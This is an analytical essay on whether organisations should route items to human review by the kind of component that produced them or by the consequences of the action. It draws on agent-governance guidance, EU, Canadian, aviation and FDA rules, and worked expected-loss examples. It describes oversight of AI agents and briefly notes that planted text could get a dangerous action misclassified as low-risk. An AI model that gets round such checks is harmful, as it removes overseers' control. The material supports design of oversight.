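# Allocating human review by component type or by consequence of action

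## Two ways to decide what a person must check

In a *human review*, a person examines an output or a proposed action and can stop or change it, before it takes effect or soon afterwards. The output may come from an AI model, software that follows fixed rules, or another employee. Hardly any organisation has enough people to review everything, and AI agents have made the shortage worse. An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses tools to act, such as by running commands or sending messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions.

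An organisation therefore needs a *gate*, a rule that decides which items go to review. A *type gate* sends an item to review because of the kind of component that produced it. This *component type* could be an AI model, a fixed-rule program or a trainee. A *consequence gate* sends an item to review because of what the action could do, regardless of who or what proposed it.

Suppose a company sells booking software to hotels. An AI model corrects a misspelt word on a help page, and an experienced engineer writes a command to delete the records of customers who have closed their accounts. The engineer has reversed the date condition, so the command would delete the records of customers who are still paying. If the company requires a person to check whatever AI writes, which is a type gate, the spelling correction waits for a colleague while the deletion runs at once. If it instead requires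 a person to check whatever destroys data or moves money, which is a consequence gate, the correction goes live within seconds and a second engineer has a chance to notice the error before the deletion runs.

A gate on AI-written work and a gate on dangerous work both stop an AI-written change to the card-payment code, and neither stops a spelling correction by a human. They differ on harmless AI output, which only the first stops, and on dangerous work by people or ordinary programs, which only the second stops. The choice therefore matters most to a company that produces a lot of either. If AI writes nearly everything, the first gate stops nearly everything, so it no longer helps the company decide what a person must check.

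### Stakes, reversibility and novelty

"Consequence" covers three separate things. *Stakes* are the size of the harm if the action is wrong. *Reversibility* is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly and easily. *Novelty* is how much the case differs from cases where people already know how well the system performs.

The booking company's weekly newsletter shows how the three factors can lead to different decisions. Nobody can recall an email from 200,000 inboxes, so on reversibility alone a person should review every issue. But the stakes are low, since a wrong opening time causes a few complaints, and the team has sent 150 issues in the same way. If an AI agent then writes an issue in Portuguese for the first time, the likely harm barely changes and the email still can't be recalled, but nobody knows how good the agent's Portuguese is. Whether this newsletter needs a review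 depends on which of the three factors the gate uses and how it weighs them.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by reversibility and impact. Deny rules first block some actions, allow rules then approve low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The gate does not sort by novelty, but unforeseen kinds of action also go to a person because they match no rule.

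Reversibility is harder to judge than it seems, because it depends on somebody noticing the mistake while it can still be fixed. If the company keeps backups for thirty days, a wrong deletion is permanent unless somebody notices it within that time.

Whether an action is novel depends partly on which component performs it. Writing in Portuguese is new for the agent but routine for a translator from Lisbon. The 2019 article *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* explains why this matters for machine learning. A usually reliable system may confidently give a wrong answer, instead of failing safely, when an input is unlike anything in its training data. A consequence gate that counts novelty must therefore partly consider who or what did the work.

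Some requests for a person's input have little to do with harm. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) separates high-stakes and irreversible actions from cases where an agent needs a person to clear up an ambiguity before it spends much effort on the wrong task. Wasted effort matters too, but a rule that requires review only of potentially damaging actions will usually not prevent it.

### When the review happens, and what it covers

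A person can review an action before, during or after it happens, and the timing matters as much as the choice of items. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives four examples of actions that an agent cannot take back: emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and the release of code to live systems. It argues that reviewing these afterwards is not enough where the irreversible outcome would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible action. A colleague can review the spelling correction days later, but one who reviews the deletion afterwards can only tell the company what it has lost.

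Review beforehand causes delay. An agent that stops for every approval loses much of the speed that made it worth using, and managers under pressure may respond by narrowing what they review. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes software that identifies which of the agent's planned steps depend on the one awaiting approval and lets the others continue.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a scale of human involvement. At one end, a person approves every action. At the next level, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. It then needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the other end, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

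Reviewers also differ in whether they see a single action, a whole plan, or a whole component, as when a team tests a new model for a month before letting anyone use it. Zhu and Cai point out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches by having the person preview the plan, then confirm individual steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the reviewer judges the related changes together.

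Thinking by type is most natural when a person reviews a whole component, because they are judging how well a particular model or trainee does a certain sort of work. A model or trainee that does the work well can still issue a single command with the date the wrong way round.

### The case for each gate

A type gate needs very little judgement, because the team usually knows which changes came from an AI model and nobody has to predict what a change might do. An auditor can later compare the list of AI-written changes with the list of sign-offs to find gaps. A consequence gate requires a person or program to estimate harm in advance, and an estimate that is too low lets a dangerous action through without review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* treats the accuracy of this sorting as critical. Categories that are too coarse block safe actions, and categories that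 are too fine are hard to maintain.

Another argument for the type gate is that people know little about how AI models fail. Mitchell and colleagues describe systems that invent plausible content, have abilities nobody programmed or anticipated, and go wrong in new ways. They add that no test before deployment can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. An experienced engineer knows roughly how trainees go wrong and where to look, but that knowledge may not exist yet for a new model. Even the estimate that an action is minor becomes less reliable, because the model that corrected the spelling might also have altered a link further down the page. On this view, the type gate is a sensible precaution while people learn what the component does.

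A type gate can also settle who is accountable for the result. When a company requires a named engineer to sign off on each AI-written change, that engineer cannot later hold the model responsible. IMDA is concerned about this because several firms and teams may contribute to one agent, and it can become unclear which of them is accountable.

The argument for a consequence gate is that reviewers have limited attention. Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as a scarce resource that should go to decisions that need human judgement. An engineer who spends the afternoon approving spelling corrections has less attention left for a deletion. A review is more valuable when it could prevent more harm, and when it is more likely that the item is wrong and the reviewer will notice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this idea by sorting actions into three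 tiers. Low-risk requests to read data proceed with a log entry, medium-risk operations pass through automatic checks on the server, and external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments need fresh approval from the owner. On this account, reserving approval prompts for consequential actions keeps them meaningful, although the right number of prompts remains an open question.

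A consequence gate also applies the same check to an action whether a person or a machine initiates it. The engineer's deletion would do the same damage if an agent had written it, or if it were part of a maintenance script that had run every night for years. After an interruption at its cloud business, Amazon listed mandatory peer review for access to live systems among its new safeguards, and said that misconfigured access permissions can cause problems with any developer tool, "AI-powered or not".

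A gate that judges actions one at a time will pass many trivial changes that together do real harm. *Agent-Native Applications* offers a partial remedy, in which the software that coordinates the agents calls in a person when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost across the whole job.

Most real policies combine the two approaches. The scope of IMDA's framework, for example, depends on type. It concentrates on agents built on generative AI, so a conventional script that deletes a database falls outside its focus, however high the stakes. Within that scope, the framework calls for human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists two more triggers from the framework, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries.

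Press reports in March 2026 described both kinds of gate at Amazon after a run of outages on its retail site. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relayed a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. That would be a type gate based on both the tool and the rank of the person using it. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cited a promise in an internal note of "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail business. This consequence gate was aimed at roughly 335 systems that can directly affect customers, according to NDTV, which drew on Business Insider.

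Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who work with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If that account is right, requiring approval for AI-written code would not have stopped the engineer, but requiring it for all AI-assisted work might have, provided the engineer mentioned the advice.

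### Terms from the study of alerts

Much of the vocabulary for judging a gate comes from hospitals and from research on automation. *Clinical decision support* is software that warns or advises clinicians about a particular patient, and in electronic prescribing it commonly uses alerts. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated prescribing system for *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. An alert appeared after the user entered a prescription, and the user could remove the medicine or override the alert with a stated reason. A *hard stop* is stricter because it blocks the order until the prescriber changes it or someone else agrees to it.

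The *override rate* is the share of alerts that users dismiss, rightly or wrongly. Interpreting it requires two other figures. The *base rate* is the share of items under review that are wrong, and the *detection rate* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Suppose prescribing software raises 1,000 alerts in a month and ten of the orders behind them are mistakes, a base rate of 1%. Prescribers withdraw seven of the ten and override the other 993 alerts. Their detection rate is 70%, and 990 of their overrides are correct, so their override rate of 99.3% does not by itself show negligence.

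*Alert fatigue* is the loss of attention to warnings from seeing many that need no action. A prescriber who has rightly dismissed 300 alerts may dismiss the next without reading it, and users of coding agents may similarly come to approve prompts by habit.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion, or the absence of a warning, over other available evidence. Lyell and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. Errors of omission matter for both kinds of gate. If colleagues take the absence of a review request as a sign that an item is safe, they are less likely to notice a problem that the gate missed.

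Most research on automation bias comes from aviation and process control, as Lyell and colleagues note. But hospitals have a far longer record than AI agents on the narrower question of which items should interrupt a person. Electronic prescribing was routine by 2017, while the use of agents began to rise sharply in 2025. Prescribers also repeat a similar task many times a day, in software that can log each alert and response, so researchers can count what people did with the warnings. A drug alert is close to a consequence gate because it depends on the danger in the order and applies to consultants and trainees alike. The comparison is imperfect because the person who answers the alert usually wrote the order.

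## What laws and engineering standards make the trigger for review

Laws, government directives and engineering standards also contain review gates, and because they are written down, anyone can examine how they work. This section looks at what brings an item under a rule and what then decides how much human review it gets. Many rule-writers have used component type to set the rule's scope and consequence to set the amount of review. Their choices are good evidence of what institutions have been able to agree on, but not of whether the reviews catch errors, which depends on what reviewers do.

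### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to a kind of component, the "AI system". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the definition as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Inference is the key requirement, and a recital in the Act excludes software that only executes rules people have written. The booking company's nightly maintenance script is therefore outside the law, whatever it deletes. The category extends beyond machine learning, though. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, includes expert systems in its list of AI technologies for the bodies that certify products.

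Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas of use, such as education or the administration of justice. The Act accounts for consequence only coarsely, because legislators judged whole areas of use in advance and the classification applies to a system rather than to its individual actions.

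*AI Agents Under EU Law* shows how much an agent's risk classification depends on its area of use. Most of the agents it surveys share one design, a language model that calls software tools, but an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that writes, tests and commits code normally is not. The Act's rules on human oversight apply to the booking company's recruitment agent, part of whose work is to find free slots for interviews, but not to its coding agent, even if that agent deletes the records of paying customers.

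Article 14 contains the oversight rules, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current wording. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to "automation bias", disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For most systems, the article does not specify which outputs a person has to look at.

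Nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could deprive someone of their liberty.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The Act's original bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and some duties to tell people about AI-generated content and chatbots have applied since August 2026. The July 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. A system put on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply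 by August 2030.

When the duties start, regulators will have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. A stop button and a training manual could satisfy a checklist even if no one has measured how many wrong outputs the overseer catches.

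### Decisions that no person has made

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Its scope therefore depends on both type and consequence. The type condition is that the decision is solely automated, and a fixed-rule program can meet it as readily as an AI model. The consequence condition covers an automated loan refusal but not an automatic font change on the lender's website.

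AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the exception is contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result, so the law guarantees review only to those who ask for it, after the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to make automated decisions easier. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that a compromise text in the Council of member states appeared to have dropped that change.

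A rule that applies only when no human took part can be avoided by adding a human. European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this by specifying in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture does not count. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, holding that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender takes the final step. Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined how Uber deactivated drivers' accounts and found that human involvement was little more than symbolic. Courts therefore have to assess the quality of a review before they can decide whether the rule applies.

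### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments. It covers any system, tool or statistical model that helps make an administrative decision about a client, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes rules-based programs as well as machine learning. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also places in scope systems that only support the official who decides. The directive does not cover an official who makes the same decision without such a tool.

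Before a system goes live, the department must assess its impact. The result places the system on one of four levels, which the directive's 2023 text describes as follows.

| Level | Impact | Typical duration and reversibility | Human role in each decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | None required | No special approval |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and likely reversible | None required | No special approval |
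| III | High | Ongoing and difficult to reverse | People intervene at set points, and a person makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | Very high | Perpetual and irreversible | As at Level III | Treasury Board |

The human role changes only once, between Levels II and III. An irreversible decision gets no more human review than one that is difficult to reverse, although the system needs higher-level approval before it can run. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest amendments to June 2025 and describes them as strengthening transparency, senior accountability and testing.

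The description of every level mentions reversibility and duration, but the level depends on a score. In the current version (May 2026) of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Twenty of them concern impact, including reversibility and duration, and are worth up to 52 points. Questions about the data are worth up to 55. The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the kind of decision. Level III begins at 51% of the total.

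Because of how the score is weighted, the requirement for human review can depend less on consequences than the descriptions of the levels suggest. A system with the maximum points for its impact and for the kind of decision it makes, and no points for anything else, scores 60 out of 169, or 36%. That puts it in Level II, where no person has to take part. A system with no points for impact could in principle score all the other 117 points, or 69%, and need a human decision every time. Such extremes are unlikely, since a harmful system will usually score on several counts.

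Good safeguards can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the available marks for consultation and other safeguards deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 95 points (56%) drops to about 81 points (48%) and moves from Level III to Level II. The people affected are then no longer guaranteed that a person makes the final decision, because the department has adopted measures such as better data checks and an audit trail.

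The 2023 text contains little that would show whether the officials who make those final decisions ever disagree with the software. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed that departments record each time a person overrides a system and use the records to correct problems.

### Aircraft software and medical advice

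Aviation has the most finely graded of these rules. DO-178C, a standard for software on board aircraft, sets the rigour of development by what would happen if the software failed. The standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and aviation regulators accept it as a basis for certification. Each level of rigour carries objectives, such as showing that tests exercise every statement in the code. Some objectives require independence, which means that someone other than the author does the checking or a tool does an equivalent job.

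| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

DO-178C requires almost as many checks in total at Level C as at Level A, but the number that must be independent, meaning done by someone other than the author, falls from 30 to 5. The standard reserves most independent checks for software whose failure could kill people. A senior engineer's Level A code needs the same independent checks as a trainee's. Component type still determines which standard applies, because DO-178C covers only software and the electronic hardware beside it has its own standard.

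DO-330, the companion standard to DO-178C for software tools, also considers component type, but it takes into account whether anyone verifies the tool's output, which a type gate usually doesn't. Engineers must qualify a tool, meaning produce evidence about the tool itself, if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. A program that generates code needs no qualification if engineers check the generated code as thoroughly as they would their own. If they skip those checks on Level A software, the program must meet the strictest of five sets of requirements. The requirements are lighter for a testing tool that could miss an error but not introduce one.

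Under this logic, the booking company would not need extra sign-off for AI-written code that went through the same review and tests as other code. If it stopped checking the code, it would need evidence that the model was reliable enough for the job, and it would need more evidence for the card-payment system than for the help pages.

American law on clinical decision support also makes a great deal depend on whether a person can check the output. In 2016 Congress took some of this software out of the legal definition of a medical device, which spares its makers the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's guidance, which it revised in January 2026, explains the four conditions:

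- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

These conditions apply to AI models and fixed-rule programs alike. They do not include the severity of the patient's condition, so advice on chemotherapy can qualify as readily as advice on vitamins. Urgency does matter, because a clinician with seconds to act has no time to review the reasoning. The FDA can still regulate exempt software as a device if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm to health. For software that remains a device, the agency sets requirements largely by risk.

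Under the 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against otherwise qualifying software because it offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate. The exemption still depends on what the clinician is able to review, so a maker can satisfy this requirement by displaying the reasons for a recommendation, whether or not anyone reads them.

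### Tiers for AI agents

The newest guidance for AI agents is voluntary and ties review to the individual action. The companion report to the consensus document that Singapore convened in 2026 advises developers and deployers to match human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of an agent's next action. One of its examples is OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world effects, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

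Guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is more detailed. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run without review. Medium-risk actions proceed while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. An irreversible action therefore needs a person's approval even when little is at stake, as the booking company's newsletter would every week.

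AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sets different thresholds, allowing only read-only operations to proceed without review. Low-risk writes, which change something, need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and external messages need stricter approval. A small, easily reversed correction to a help page would therefore run unattended under the other AWS advice but need a reviewer under this one. A company that accepts the principle of tiers must still decide which tier ordinary work belongs in.

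The same guidance includes a rough test of novelty, since the gate can consider how often a request occurs, its time of day, its source and any recent anomalies, as well as the kind of action. AWS also warns against leaving the final classification to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because an attacker could plant text there that gets a dangerous action marked as low-risk. It recommends fixed rules for that final decision.

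A reviewer may also approve a pattern once, so that later actions matching it proceed without another review. AWS recommends limiting each such approval to a particular command, set of parameters or resource. For riskier operations, it recommends either not allowing these approvals or having someone reconfirm them periodically. Approving all future deletions, for instance, would remove human oversight of deletions.

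All this advice allocates review by consequence, whereas the sign-off rule that press reports attributed to Amazon's retail business was based on tool and seniority. But like IMDA's framework, the advice covers only agents. The Singapore report also varies the intensity of review by component. It advises relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so two agents proposing the same action could face different checks.

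### When the scope depends on how people use a tool

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, shows a problem that can arise when component type determines what gets reviewed. The law covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and gender bias, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit covers the tool as a whole, and the law doesn't require a person to review any particular rejection.

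A tool falls under the law only if employers use its score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. The law therefore covers an employer that uses ranking software to reject everyone below a certain score. It arguably does not cover an employer that buys the same software but tells recruiters to consider the score alongside the CV and interview, even if they follow the score almost every time.

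In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check whether 391 employers had published the required documents and record what a job applicant would encounter. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

Those percentages do not measure compliance, because an employer with nothing on its website might use no such tool, might use one but have concluded that its recruiters kept enough discretion for the law not to apply, or might be breaking the law. Outside investigators could not tell which. The published audits compared how often a tool favoured each group with how often it favoured the most favoured group. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. That could mean that the tools treated people fairly, but it could equally mean that employers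 with worse results decided that the law did not apply to them.

A rule that triggers review by component type is usually easy to audit, but the New York definition lacks much of that advantage because it depends on how heavily recruiters rely on a score. A law that covered every program that ranks applicants would be easier to enforce, but it would also cover many harmless spreadsheets.

### Who decides that an effect is significant

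A trigger based on consequence has a different problem, because the organisation that judges whether an effect is serious enough for review is often the one that would have to pay for the review.

Courts can disagree about whether an automated decision affects people significantly. In 2021 an Amsterdam district court found that Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion two years later. The judges disagreed mainly about what "significantly" means, rather than about the software or its effect on drivers' earnings. A company must decide what the word means before any court has ruled.

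The AI Act leaves much of this judgement to the provider. A system in one of the eight listed areas can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes and documents this assessment, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation. The provider must also enter the system in an EU database, but the July 2026 regulation removed the entry's short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. Under the same regulation, the provider's declared purpose determines whether an AI system in a regulated product counts as performing a safety function.

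Canadian departments likewise score their own systems, but they must publish the results, which lets outsiders dispute them. Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer should select the option with the lowest score. A team that has not investigated whether a decision is reversible can therefore end up with a lower impact level than one that has found it is irreversible.

Aviation leaves less room for this. Its severity categories refer to concrete outcomes such as deaths, injuries and the crew's ability to cope, and a certification authority must accept the manufacturer's safety assessment before the aircraft enters service. People can still disagree about severity despite these definitions, but the manufacturer does not make the final decision on how much checking its own software needs.

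## The arithmetic of a limited review budget

Most of the rules described so far mix type and consequence, but few specify how much review an item should get. A short calculation is one way to decide. It also shows when a gate on component type prevents more harm than a gate on consequence.

### What one review is worth

Call the chance that an item is wrong *p*, the loss if nobody corrects it *L*, and the detection rate *d*. Without a review, the expected loss from the item is p × L. A reviewer who catches the share d of errors removes that share of the expected loss. The review also has a cost, *c*, which covers the reviewer's time and the harm from delay. So:

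value of a review = p × L × d − c

Suppose a change to the booking company's card-payment code has a 4% chance of being wrong, an error would cost $100,000, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. Reviewing the change prevents an expected loss of 0.04 × $100,000 × 0.6 = $2,400. If the reviewer's time costs $50 and the delay costs another $100, the net benefit is $2,250. For a help-page change with the same chance of error but a loss of $500, a review prevents an expected loss of $12, which is less than the cost of ten minutes of an engineer's time.

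The detection rate, d, should count only errors that the company then corrects. A reviewer who notices a fault but has no power to stop the action has a d of zero. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves more generally that when a person advises on a choice among a fixed set of actions, consulting them is worth exactly the expected gain from the cases in which their opinion changes the action.

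They illustrate it with 500 chest X-rays, an image-reading model and five radiologists, judging each radiologist against the majority view of the other four. When every correct answer counted equally, readings that added more information were usually worth more. The researchers then gave correctly clearing a healthy patient five times the value of correctly finding disease. Under those values, it made sense to act on a finding of disease only when the chance of disease exceeded five in six. Few readings could move an estimate across that threshold, so the reviews were worth almost nothing, even though the radiologists knew as much as before. Even among the tenth of images on which a radiologist and the model disagreed most, about 97% of readings would have left the decision unchanged.

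Reversibility lowers L. Suppose a wrong deletion would cost the company $100,000 if the records were gone for good, and $2,000 if somebody restored them from a backup. If there is a 90% chance that somebody notices the mistake before the backup expires, the expected loss is 0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $100,000 = $11,800. With a 50% chance, it is $51,000.

The company is less certain of p when the work is new. If an agent has corrected thousands of help pages, the company can estimate its error rate closely. If it has written 20 newsletters in Portuguese without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A single review decision depends only on the average, so an agent that is equally likely to have an error rate of 2% or 30% has a p of 16%. But reviewing a new kind of work also helps the company estimate p, which improves its later decisions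 about what to review. The formula leaves out this benefit, so it undervalues the first few reviews of any new kind of work.

### Ranking by value per minute

Reviews vary in length, so a company that is short of reviewers should start with the reviews that prevent the most loss per minute. Suppose checking a change to access permissions prevents $600 in losses and takes five minutes, while checking a payment change prevents $2,400 and takes an hour. The company should check the permissions change first, because that review prevents $120 in losses per minute, compared with $40 for the payment change.

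Ranking reviews by value per minute can go wrong when little time is left. If the reviewer has exactly an hour, starting with the permissions change leaves 55 minutes, too little for the payment change, which would have averted four times as much harm. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that finding the best set of reviews is a knapsack problem, like choosing which objects of different weights and values to fit into a bag. Ranking by value per minute is a shortcut that works well when each review takes a small part of the available time.

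Their own formula for review value multiplies the chance that an answer is wrong by its impact and by how readily someone could fix it, then divides by the cost of review. They tested it on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by chance of error and ranking by review value both selected almost nothing but wrong answers. But the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of the errors selected by chance of error, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value.

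No human reviewers took part, and the ranking relied on assumed scores for how fixable each type of error is. The review-value list also left more of the severe errors unreviewed. In one run, it skipped every answer that overstated the scope of a finding, because such errors are hard to fix. A company that gives low priority to errors its reviewers rarely catch may need better reviewers or another safeguard against those errors.

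Shah and colleagues also tested ranking the X-rays to choose which ones a radiologist should read. The radiologist read 10% of the images, and every correct decision counted equally. Choosing images at random raised the share of correct decisions by 3.9 percentage points. Choosing those where the radiologist would add the most information raised it by 4.6 points, and choosing those where a reading was most likely to improve the decision raised it by 8.8 points.

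Component type helps estimate p, and consequence measures L. A gate based only on type ranks items by p, as if every error were equally harmful, while one based only on consequence ranks them by L, as if every component were equally likely to be wrong. Both are special cases of the formula, and each works well when its assumption is roughly true.

### When the stakes vary widely

Suppose the booking company makes 1,000 changes a day and has time to review 100 of them properly, catching 60% of the errors in those 100. AI-made changes are wrong 4% of the time and human-made changes 2% of the time.

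| Kind of change | Number per day | Chance of error | Loss per error | Loss averted by one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made, high-stakes | 30 | 4% | $100,000 | $2,400 |
| Human-made, high-stakes | 20 | 2% | $100,000 | $1,200 |
| AI-made, low-stakes | 570 | 4% | $500 | $12 |
| Human-made, low-stakes | 380 | 2% | $500 | $6 |

A consequence gate sends all 50 high-stakes changes to review and averts an expected $96,000 a day, with half the reviewers' time left over. A type gate sends all 600 AI-made changes to review, but the reviewers can handle only 100. If the company picks those 100 at random, about five will be high-stakes, and the reviews will avert an expected $13,140 a day. Picking 100 at random from all 1,000 changes would avert only slightly less, $10,512.

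The company could instead have its reviewers spend the same number of hours on all 600 AI-made changes, giving each change a sixth of the time. If the detection rate fell by the same factor, to 0.1, the reviews would again avert $13,140. A quick look may do better, because some errors are obvious. At a detection rate of 0.15, reviewing all 600 would avert $19,710, about a fifth of what the consequence gate averts.

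The consequence gate does better because AI-made changes are only twice as likely to be wrong as engineers' changes, while high-stakes errors cost 200 times as much as low-stakes ones. Reviewing a low-stakes AI change would be worth only $300 even if the change were certain to be wrong, which is a quarter of the value of reviewing an engineer's high-stakes change.

These figures assume that the company knows which changes are high-stakes, but real ratings will miss some. The gate averts an average of $1,920 for each high-stakes change it catches. If it misses AI-made and human-made changes equally often, it averts more than the random draw of AI changes once it catches more than about 14% of the high-stakes changes, or seven of the 50. The spare capacity is also enough to review 50 false alarms.

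Component type is still useful for choosing among high-stakes changes. If the company had time for only 30 reviews, reviewing 30 AI-made high-stakes changes would avert $72,000 in losses, while reviewing 30 of the 50 high-stakes changes at random would avert $57,600.

### When every error costs the same

The result reverses if the stakes are the same for every change and the components' error rates differ greatly. Suppose 600 of the day's changes are AI-made and 400 are human-made, and every error costs $10,000. The AI is wrong 10% of the time and the engineers 0.5%. A consequence gate can't rank changes with equal stakes, so it can do no better than a random draw, and 100 reviews avert $37,200 in losses. Using the same 100 reviews on AI-made changes averts $60,000.

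Something like this could happen when a company gives a new and unreliable model a large volume of similar work, such as entering supplier invoices. The advantage lasts only as long as the difference in error rates. If the model improved until it made errors as rarely as the engineers, both gates would avert $3,000 a day, and knowing which invoices the model had entered would no longer help.

The two examples show that a company choosing a gate needs to find out how much error rates differ between its components and how much losses differ between its actions. They cannot show which gate a particular company should adopt, because their figures are invented.

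### Small errors that one component repeats

This section has so far treated each error as a separate event, but software errors often share a cause. This is the best argument for a gate on component type. Fifty clerks who process refunds will make different mistakes, while one faulty program can make the same mistake every time. If it overpays 10,000 refunds by $20 each, the company loses $200,000. A consequence gate that sends refunds above $500 to a person may never stop any of them.

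Applying the formula to one refund at a time also understates the value of review. Each refund is certain to be wrong, but with $20 at stake and a detection rate of 0.6, a review appears to avert a loss of only $12. A reviewer who noticed the fault at the hundredth refund could prevent the remaining 9,900 overpayments, worth $198,000.

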